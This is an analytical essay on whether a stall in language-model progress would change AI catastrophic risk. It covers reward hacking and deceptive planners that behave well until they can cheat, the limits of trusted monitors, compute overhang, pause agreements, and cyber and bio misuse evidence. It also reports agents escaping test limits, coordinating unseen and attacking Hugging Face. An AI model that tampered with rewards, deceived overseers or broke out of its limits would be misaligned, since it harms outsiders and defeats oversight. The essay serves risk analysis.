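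A successor's motives would have to come from its reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that produces real concern for people. Rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour does not ensure such concern, because a machine can earn the same reward by behaving well or by misbehaving without getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable planner to learn to avoid getting caught, and to act kindly until it has an opportunity to do otherwise.

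The system would also keep learning while it worked, so its aims could shift after testing. Many safety plans rely on a weaker, trusted AI to check a sample of a stronger one's decisions. Byrnes argues that if the stronger system had spent six months building a company, the checker could not judge even 0.1% of its decisions without learning most of what the stronger system had learned, and that this learning could change the checker's aims too.

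Each step is plausible, but the argument depends on accurately describing a machine that does not exist. Psychopaths show that intelligence does not guarantee concern for others, but not how often a different learning system would lack it. Developers might also combine a brain-like learner with a language model and keep some of the imitated habits, which would contradict the argument's central premise.

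### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

Some leading reinforcement learning researchers want to build roughly what Byrnes fears. In a 2025 book chapter, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from their own experience rather than from human data. The rewards would come from measurable signals, such as profits, exam results or heart rate. For example, if a user asked for help getting fit, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then adjust how it weighs these signals based on the user's satisfaction.

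Put simply, the reward is:

**R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ**

Silver argues that the system would be adaptable because human feedback can change the weight it gives to each signal from the world. If an AI told to make paperclips began to cause distress, people's reactions would change the weights and it would stop. He does not claim to have the answers, and says the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

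Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that changing the weights doesn't help if the AI can corrupt every signal. The AI could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Expressions of happiness and distress are signals too, and the AI could use threats or manipulation to get the ones it wanted. Developers have already seen harmless versions of this. An AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game drove in circles and never finished the course.

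In that case developers could change the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to work until an AI can foresee it. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for honest coaching, 100 for tampering that succeeds, and nothing if its developers catch it and shut it down. Tampering has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 10%. A weak system with a 5% chance would behave well in every test, while a stronger one with the same aims and a 50% chance would cheat. Good behaviour in the weaker system would therefore be poor evidence that the stronger one would behave well.

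Rewarding only short-term results would reduce a system's incentive to seize control, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. One reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward cheating before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes answered that developers will correct the cheating they can see, which does not require a general solution.

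He makes a good case that the chapter contains no adequate safety plan. His broader claim, that every reward function of this kind would produce a dangerous agent, is harder to establish because his examples assume an AI that pursues its reward relentlessly and can outwit the people around it. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputes the first assumption. Its author once spent thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking, and now attributes that work to the mistaken belief that reinforcement learning produces agents whose goal is reward. Training could instead leave an agent with a looser set of habits that earned reward in the past. This would make extreme schemes less likely, though the habits might still include deception.

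### Designs meant to be safe from the start

LeCun also wants AI that plans with a learned world model, but he thinks the design makes safety easier. In what he calls objective-driven AI, the system imagines the results of possible actions and chooses the action with the lowest total cost:

**chosen action = the action that minimises (task cost + guardrail cost) of the predicted outcome**

In LeCun's system, the task objective would measure how far the outcome is from what the user asked for. Engineers would also build in a guardrail objective, which the system cannot learn to ignore. A language model learns a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which a clever prompt may get around, whereas LeCun's system would check the guardrails every time it made a plan.

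This is an advantage where engineers can write the rule down. A household robot could have a high cost for moving a knife quickly near a person. It is much harder to write a cost for deceiving someone or for gaining too much power. Guardrails also can't prevent a harm that the world model fails to predict. Byrnes objected that LeCun's proposal included only a couple of sentences on this problem and made no progress on it. The two agree on much of the design and disagree mainly about whether ordinary engineering will produce suitable costs before the systems become dangerous.

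Bengio would avoid giving the most capable AI any goals. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

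A system without goals has no motive to deceive its users. But people could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this, because agents are worth more than advisers. The guardrail would also need a very strict threshold. If an agent took a million actions a day and the guardrail allowed any with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the risk could still reach about 31% a year in the worst case, where every action fell just below the limit.

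### Reasons a successor might be no harder

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to *Foom & Doom 2*, grants that systems like MuZero may differ greatly from language models in how hard they are to align. But he expects many safety techniques to work on both. These include human feedback, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and control (limiting the damage a system could do even if its aims were bad). He also expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, which would give developers time to adapt these techniques.

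Byrnes doubts that human feedback would transfer to a brain-like system. In a language model, feedback makes small adjustments to behaviour that pre-training has already produced, and developers often limit how far it can change the model. Without that limit, the model produces nonsense that happens to score well, such as the same word repeated. A brain-like system would have to learn all its behaviour from reward, and if its learning method were powerful enough to work, a flaw in the reward could make it competently pursue the wrong goal instead of producing nonsense. Control seems more likely to transfer, since a locked-down computer restricts any program, although a far more capable system would be better at escaping.

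A new design could also give engineers more control over an AI's motives. Byrnes himself thinks they would be able to choose the innate drives of a brain-like AI directly, and that the human drives for compassion and following norms might amount to dozens or hundreds of lines of code. If neuroscientists worked out that code, a brain-like AI might be easier to align than a language model, whose motives are spread across billions of numbers. Byrnes is trying to work it out but does not claim to be close.

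Sutton has suggested that people are projecting their fears onto machines that do not exist yet. Byrnes answers that Sutton is happy to reason about the abilities of those machines. That is fair, but we can only reason about designs that someone has described. If current methods stall, the method that replaces them might be one that neither Sutton nor Byrnes has considered, and there is no general reason to expect an unknown method to be harder to align than language models.

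### Comparing the designs

Researchers have measured how language models behave, finding for example that Astra is harder to monitor but does better on alignment tests. They have also documented reward cheating in game-playing programs. Claims about the motives of more powerful designs still rest on argument. The table's entries for speed of arrival are judgments, except the one for language models.

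| | Language models | Brain-like reinforcement learners | Objective-driven world models | Non-agentic predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of goals | Imitated text, and increasingly reward | Reward function | Task costs and built-in guardrails | None intended, but users could supply them |
| Readability | Partial, and lower in Astra | Low, unless designers add tools for inspection | Guardrails readable, learned world model less so | High if people can follow the theories |
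| Speed of arrival | Mostly gradual so far | Sudden according to Byrnes, gradual according to Greenblatt | Probably gradual | Probably gradual |
| Reuse of present safety methods | High, but falling for monitoring | Disputed | Partial | Partial, with less need for control |
| Main evidence | Tests and everyday use | Theory, the human brain, game-playing programs | Theory and early prototypes | Theory |

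A successor to language models should be compared with language models that had become transformative, not with the ones people use now. Byrnes argues that if language models ever became transformative, it would be through much more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would remove most of what makes them safe today. They might then invent the more dangerous kind of AI themselves. So he wrote in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he would be only "slightly less concerned" if language models were enough to produce transformative AI.

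The toy example from the first section shows how large the difference would have to be. There, a stall changed the chance that language models would be the first route to much stronger AI by 2100 from 60% to 10%, and the chance for other routes from 30% to 70%. If L is the probability of catastrophe when language models arrive first and S is the probability when a successor does, the stall raises the total risk when:

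**0.1L + 0.7S > 0.6L + 0.3S, which simplifies to S > 1.25L**

If L is 20%, the successor's risk would have to exceed 25%. If heavier reinforcement learning and less readable reasoning raised L to 40%, the successor's risk would have to exceed 50%. A change of paradigm could therefore add less to the danger as language models lose their present advantages.

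## Whether a delay would make advanced AI safer when it arrives

The same AI design might be more or less dangerous in 2045 than in 2030, depending on what people did in the meantime. In the toy example from the first section, a stall lowered the chance of much stronger AI arriving by 2100 from 90% to 80%. If the chance that its arrival would lead to extinction or permanent loss of human control stayed at 20%, the stall would reduce the total risk over the century from 18% to 16%. If waiting raised that chance above 22.5%, the stall would increase the total risk.

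### What people could do with the time

The main hope is that a delay would help alignment research. Laboratories release new models every few months, so a team that spends a year studying one model may finish with results about a system that few people still use. If models changed more slowly, researchers could repeat one another's experiments and build on them.

Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the danger of later systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model around this unknown. In the model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the monthly danger from every later system by e^(−S). The model's figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts,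 with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control.

Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match that group's judgments. With that assumption, Gan calculates in a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that a year of ordinary safety research would cut later danger to about 36% of its previous level. Ignoring danger during the wait, a 75% risk would fall to about 39%, or to only 66% if research were a quarter as productive.

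Waiting also helps less if safety research goes out of date. To keep the danger below about 5% a month in this scenario, a laboratory that paused immediately would need 17.2 months of safety research if the results stayed useful. It would need 35.5 months if early research were less productive and its results became less useful as models advanced. A successor that worked differently from language models could make more of the early work useless.

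The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to use the extra years from a delay to speed up safety research and require more reliable designs. Laboratories could improve their security and learn from incidents, as OpenAI did when it repaired flaws during its pause in 2026. Society can learn from incidents only if people are using AI, and they could still use it during most kinds of stall.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that extra time is most useful just before very dangerous systems arrive, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Bostrom reaches a similar view in a 2026 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). For many settings of his models, the paper advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now,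 who will die without new medicine, so he accepts high risks that someone concerned about future generations might reject.

### Compute overhang

Waiting could also raise the danger by creating a compute overhang. If a law prevents developers from training larger models, they may keep buying chips to serve customers. When the law ends, they can immediately use those chips to train larger models.

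Suppose a stall lasts three years. The stock of chips would otherwise triple each year, as it roughly did in 2025. Small experiments double the efficiency of algorithms each year. After a financial crash, companies buy only enough chips to replace broken ones, but the new chips are better, so total computing power grows by 10% a year.

| What stops for three years | Computing power at the end | Algorithmic gains not yet used | Possible jump in effective compute |
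|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the size of training runs, by law | 27 times | None | 27 times |
| All frontier-size training runs, by law | 27 times | 8 times | 216 times |
| Chip deliveries | No change | None | None |
| Most investment | 1.3 times | None | At most 1.3 times |

Under a limit on the size of training runs, developers can still use better algorithms as soon as they find them, so only unused chips accumulate. A ban on all frontier-size runs also delays the use of better algorithms. A halt in chip deliveries creates no backlog, because developers can already use every chip they have. A funding crash creates very little backlog, although developers might move some chips from serving customers to training once funding returned.

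Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate developers would normally achieve a 27-fold increase in about two years. The three-year limit on size would therefore delay that level by only about one year, and developers might then make two years' worth of growth in a single step. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it seems. The example clearly supports the claim that a pause is less helpful than it seems. For a pause to be harmful, the sudden jump would also have to add more danger than the extra preparation removes.

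A plateau in language models could create an overhang even without a law delaying AI development. If existing models kept earning money, companies would keep buying chips to run them, and whoever invented a better algorithm could use those chips immediately. The number of chips would also determine how many copies of the new system could run. One reader of the AI Impacts essay estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that a copy runs on about eight. By those estimates, the training chips could run about 1,250 copies, and 27 times as many chips could run nearly 34,000.

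### Whether developers would catch up

AI Impacts describes two simple possibilities for AI progress after a pause. Progress might jump to where it would have been without the pause, or resume at its old rate. The truth is probably in between, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one.

There is little historical evidence that a technology fully catches up to its earlier trend after a delay. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by unusually fast growth. The only close match was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of World War II, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Drivers began setting records in jet-powered cars in 1963, and the record rose rapidly for two years without quite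 returning to the old trend.

Heninger suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and replaced the ban a year later with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and it reduces demand for the technology's inputs.

The last reason may not apply to AI, because a ban on training would still leave demand for chips to run existing models. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog also points out that progress in most technologies is limited by research, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger's search is therefore good evidence against assuming that AI would fully catch up after a delay, but weaker evidence that it would not catch up at all.

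A fast catch-up after a pause might reduce risk. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* separates the danger of having a system in use, which grows with time, from the danger of building a stronger one, which grows with each advance. A 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month scenario lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. The early system is not very dangerous to keep in use, and having more chips afterward lets developers move more quickly past more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk because developers spend the year with a more dangerous system. The result assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which people who worry about overhang dispute.

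Some people think developers should advance quickly so that no backlog of chips can form. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this suicidal while a solution to alignment is so far away. They have the better argument if safety research is productive, because racing would certainly leave less time for that research, while the jump in capabilities it is meant to avoid might not happen.

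### How growing compute weakens an agreement to wait

Countries could agree to pause together, but *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that growing compute would make such an agreement harder to sustain. In Gan's model, one country is six months ahead of another. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

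If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months throughout the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work later would have more chips. The time it would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, which is how long the leader would have to discover the secret programme and respond.

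Suppose monitoring finds a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the leader has w months to respond. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country an invented payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1 for racing, and 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds. Cheating does not pay if:

**e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1, which means mw ≥ 0.383**

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the follower's catch-up time is less than 6.9 months, so the agreement is no longer worth its cost. The table shows how other assumptions change this date.

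| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |

The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's main example, an agreement would fail less than a third of the way through such a pause unless the countries found cheaper monitoring or better terms.

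Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* probably assumes somewhat too fast a growth in compute. It cites *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which found that the compute used in training runs doubled every six months, or every ten months for the largest models. Gan applies the six-month figure to all installed chips. If the stock of chips instead tripled each year, it would double about every seven and a half months, and the agreement in Gan's formula for equal countries would last about 15 months rather than 12.

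The dates are only illustrations, because they depend on invented payoffs. With the much higher risks of the 18-month scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The direction of the effect is more reliable. If the supply of chips stalled during the pause, the time to respond would stop shrinking and an agreement would be easier to keep, unless better algorithms had the same effect as more chips.

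### More developers

A delay also lets more organisations reach the frontier. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a stall would cost about $23 million three years later, even with no change in chip prices. AI Impacts warns that a limit on training uses up the leading laboratories' head start. Those laboratories would then have less time to slow down when they reached a dangerous system.

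In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, assuming that the first to finish ends the danger from the other. A 24-month joint pause lowers this to 7%. But if the second country carries on after the first has finished, the risk is 79% even with the pause. In this example, the second country is half as productive at safety research as the first, so much of the benefit of waiting depends on sharing safety methods with whoever comes second.

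### Funding and credibility after a crash

A financial crash would leave little overhang, but it could damage the safety field. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has warned that the wealth of many of the field's donors, some of whom own stakes in Anthropic, rises and falls with AI shares. Nvidia's share price fell 60% in 2022, and Todd thinks a crash could halve donors' capital. Falling morale and hostile press coverage might then add to the harm from lost funding.

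He also expects that people who warned loudly about AI would look foolish for a while and that new laws would be harder to pass. Others fear that opponents would present a missed forecast of AGI by 2030 as proof that the warnings were a moral panic. This fear is reasonable, because government officials drew a similar conclusion from the disappointing launch of GPT-5.

A crash might have the opposite political effect. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that it would weaken the laboratories' lobbying and turn journalists against them, giving campaigners a chance to win restrictions. One answer to the forum question *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that some unemployed AI researchers would move into safety work. Both are possible, but someone would have to pay the researchers.

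Todd answers his own concern about money by arguing that funding would shrink just as dangerous AI came to be expected later. The extra time could easily be worth more than the lost money. Suppose researchers expected to have four years at full funding, and a crash halved their budget. They would need eight years to do the same work if their yearly progress were proportional to spending, but only 5.7 years if progress rose with the square root of spending, because the best projects get funded first. A crash that delayed advanced AI by several years would probably leave them better prepared, if enough of them stayed in the field.

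Extra time cannot as easily make up for lost credibility, because safety measures that only a government can impose need political support. Advocates can protect their credibility by saying in advance that a crash is possible and that their case does not depend on advanced AI arriving by a particular date.

### Which delays look helpful

A shortage of chips or electricity looks like the most useful unplanned delay, because companies would still have revenue and staff, existing models would stay in use, and little unused computing power would build up. A financial crash would probably help too, though less reliably. A plateau in language models during which companies kept buying chips would help least. Safety researchers might spend those years on systems that would soon be obsolete, while companies accumulated the computing power for their successor.

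Whether a legal limit on training helps depends largely on how it ends. AI Impacts recommends safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a limit that rises gradually, instead of a limit that expires on a fixed date. A gradual rise would spread a 27-fold increase over several years and give researchers time to study each new generation of models.

How a delay is used may matter more than how long it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan compares two 12-month pauses by the leading country while its rival keeps going. If the leader moves its research chips to safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If it uses all its chips to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71%. Both figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, and the gap between them depends on how productive safety research is, which has not been measured. Most unplanned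 stalls would resemble the second pause, because companies short of chips or money would have strong reasons to put their customers first.

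## Catastrophic risk from capabilities that already exist

During any of these delays, people would keep using the AI they already had. The formula in the first section has a separate term for existing systems. To judge how large that term might be, suppose that nobody ever trains a model stronger than the best ones of late 2026. Developers could still copy those models' abilities into cheaper models, build better software around them, and fine-tune them (train them slightly further for a particular purpose). This ignores the possibility that existing models could automate AI research and so produce stronger ones.

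A small, constant danger adds up. If existing AI posed a 0.1% chance per year of an event that caused mass death, the cumulative chance would be about 0.9% by the end of 2035 and 7% by the end of 2100. If better defences halved the yearly chance every ten years, the cumulative chance by 2100 would be only about 1.5%. But the yearly chance could rise for a while, because people can make a finished model more dangerous without replacing it.

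### How a fixed model gains abilities

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to get the same result. For example, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was at least 20.

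"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. With GPT-4's training compute estimated at $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to train one. Some techniques were expensive to use, however. Generating 100 answers and having a second model choose the best improved results on a mathematics test more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

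These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments, and many of the gains applied only to one kind of task. Developers have since built several of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into the models they sell, so today's models may have less to gain from them.

Newer tests suggest that existing models can do more than the usual evaluations show. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, usually limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt within that limit. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

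AISI also tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The difference could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least this large in the later one's favour about 18% of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulation that no previous model had completed. Part of the improvement may have come from further training, so this is weaker evidence about a fixed model than the GPT-5.5 result.

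### Cheaper models that anyone can download

A stall at the frontier would give everyone else time to catch up. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publication is irreversible. The developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

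On short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched models released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and reaches a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones in general abilities by an average of four months since January 2026. That may be too low, because *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

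OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed models on hacking, a downloadable model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. It might take longer, since AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. Some open-weight developers are also thought to train on closed models' answers, and abilities that closed models refuse to show would be harder to copy this way. But if frontier models never improved again, even a two-year lag would only delay the release of a comparable downloadable model.

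Misuse would also become cheaper. AISI calculates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. Smaller models also make misuse harder to prevent by monitoring data centres. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

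### Cyberattack

AISI's main test of autonomous attack is the simulated company network mentioned above, which it calls The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four connected parts, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and works without human help.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed it, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack once in ten attempts.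 At that rate, someone who used it against 22 similar networks would have about a 90% chance of taking over at least one.

Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulation, which has no human defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that these models can attack small, weakly defended company networks once they have access, but says it cannot be sure whether they could attack well-defended ones.

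Open-weight models also do worse against widely used software. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached the most serious level of attack for 20 of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while Kimi K3 reached it for none. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Browser makers can reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install them.

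OpenAI made the strongest official statement about the danger of an existing model on 1 September 2026, when it designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of that framework reserved the level for models that could, for example, carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of testers and trained the public version to refuse advanced hacking requests. The designation is OpenAI's own judgment, but the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that restricts what it can sell.

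Cyberattacks can do enormous damage without killing many people, as the NotPetya attack did in 2017, when it cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. To cause mass death, an attacker would probably have to disable power, water or medical care across a large region for weeks, and stop engineers from restoring them by hand. Existing models make an attempt more likely by providing skilled labour to groups that have little of it. They also help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and a stall in AI progress would help defenders more than attackers, since defenders would no longer face a stronger attacker every few months.

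### Biological and chemical weapons

The best experiment on whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory biology found only a small effect, if any. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters turned off.

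The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most procedures before failing. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

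The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI, because far fewer people succeeded than the team had expected. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result counts against very large effects, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. It also suggests that manual skill was a major obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

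Results from tests on a computer are more worrying. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of digital tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In another test, the leading model answered 43.8% of difficult questions about virus experiments correctly, compared with 22.1% for specialists answering questions in their own fields. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that AI agents match or exceed experts at tasks that combine biology with software. One model also wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot. Such robots could weaken the protection that the need for manual skill provided in the trial, though someone would still have to obtain the equipment and materials.

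Anthropic's conclusions concern more capable people and newer models. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4, one of the models later used in the trial, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

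These findings are compatible with the trial. A trained team can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so it may gain more from a model than a novice does. Mythos 5 is also a year newer than the models Hong and colleagues tested. However, the finding about Mythos 5 is Anthropic's judgment of its own product. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so it is unknown whether the effect on novices would still be small.

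The risk also depends on how many groups try to make a biological weapon. If AI doubled that number and made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes would rise 2.8-fold. The yearly chance that any group succeeds could still be low, because few groups want to kill at random and most of those that try fail.

Chemical weapons are less likely than contagious diseases to kill very large numbers of people because they don't spread from person to person. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million, around 3% of the world's population. An engineered disease could be worse, but to kill everyone it would have to reach isolated communities and overcome quarantine, vaccines and natural variation in resistance.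 No one has shown that the AI systems of late 2026 make that possible.

### Loss of control and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, though no one had told them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, though this took real effort and the help of open-weight models.

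The incident shows that existing agents can cooperate on a large scale, break out of their intended limits and harm outsiders while pursuing an ordinary task. It also shows that a leading developer can fail to notice in time. People disagreed about these important points before July because many considered such behaviour implausible in the near future.

The agents' behavior is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. They weren't trying to hurt people or gain lasting power, as far as anyone has found, and they ran on computers that OpenAI could turn off. A narrow aim is only partly reassuring if Bostrom is right that power helps with almost any goal. But an AI trying to take permanent control would have to survive a determined effort to shut it down, pay for or steal computing power for years, and eventually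 run power stations and chip factories without human help.

Existing agents are not reliable enough for this. If an agent took over networks like the one in AISI's simulation 65% of the time, it would succeed ten times in a row only about 1.3% of the time. Agents can often try again after a failure, but each failure gives people another chance to notice them. A group of agents that escaped onto the internet and kept copying itself would be a serious and expensive nuisance. If no stronger model ever arrived, people could study the group's methods and gradually close off the computers it used.

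*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an essay by someone who works for an AI safety organisation, gives an example of how the incident changed opinions. The writer had privately doubted that extinction or loss of control was plausible within a few years, but now considers serious loss of control the default outcome. This new view depends on expecting further progress, because the writer also says the weaknesses of current models "would be reassuring" if nothing better were coming.

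### Slower routes

Other arguments describe a catastrophe that happens without a dramatic attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaced people in these roles, states could raise revenue by taxing machines, and leaders would have less reason to satisfy citizens. As people lost economic influence, they would also lose political influence, which would make it harder to protect their remaining share of the economy. Eventually they might lose control permanently, without any AI having tried to take it.

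One objection is that children and pensioners keep their rights without working. But those rights are protected by people who have economic and political influence, and that protection might not continue if nearly everyone lost that influence. The argument's greater weakness here is that it requires AI that can replace people in almost every important role. The systems of late 2026 could start this process by replacing some workers and concentrating wealth, but they would still depend on people for most physical work and much supervision. As long as companies and states need people, those people can reverse the change by striking, voting or refusing orders.

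In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. These harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. A shock that a stronger society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse.

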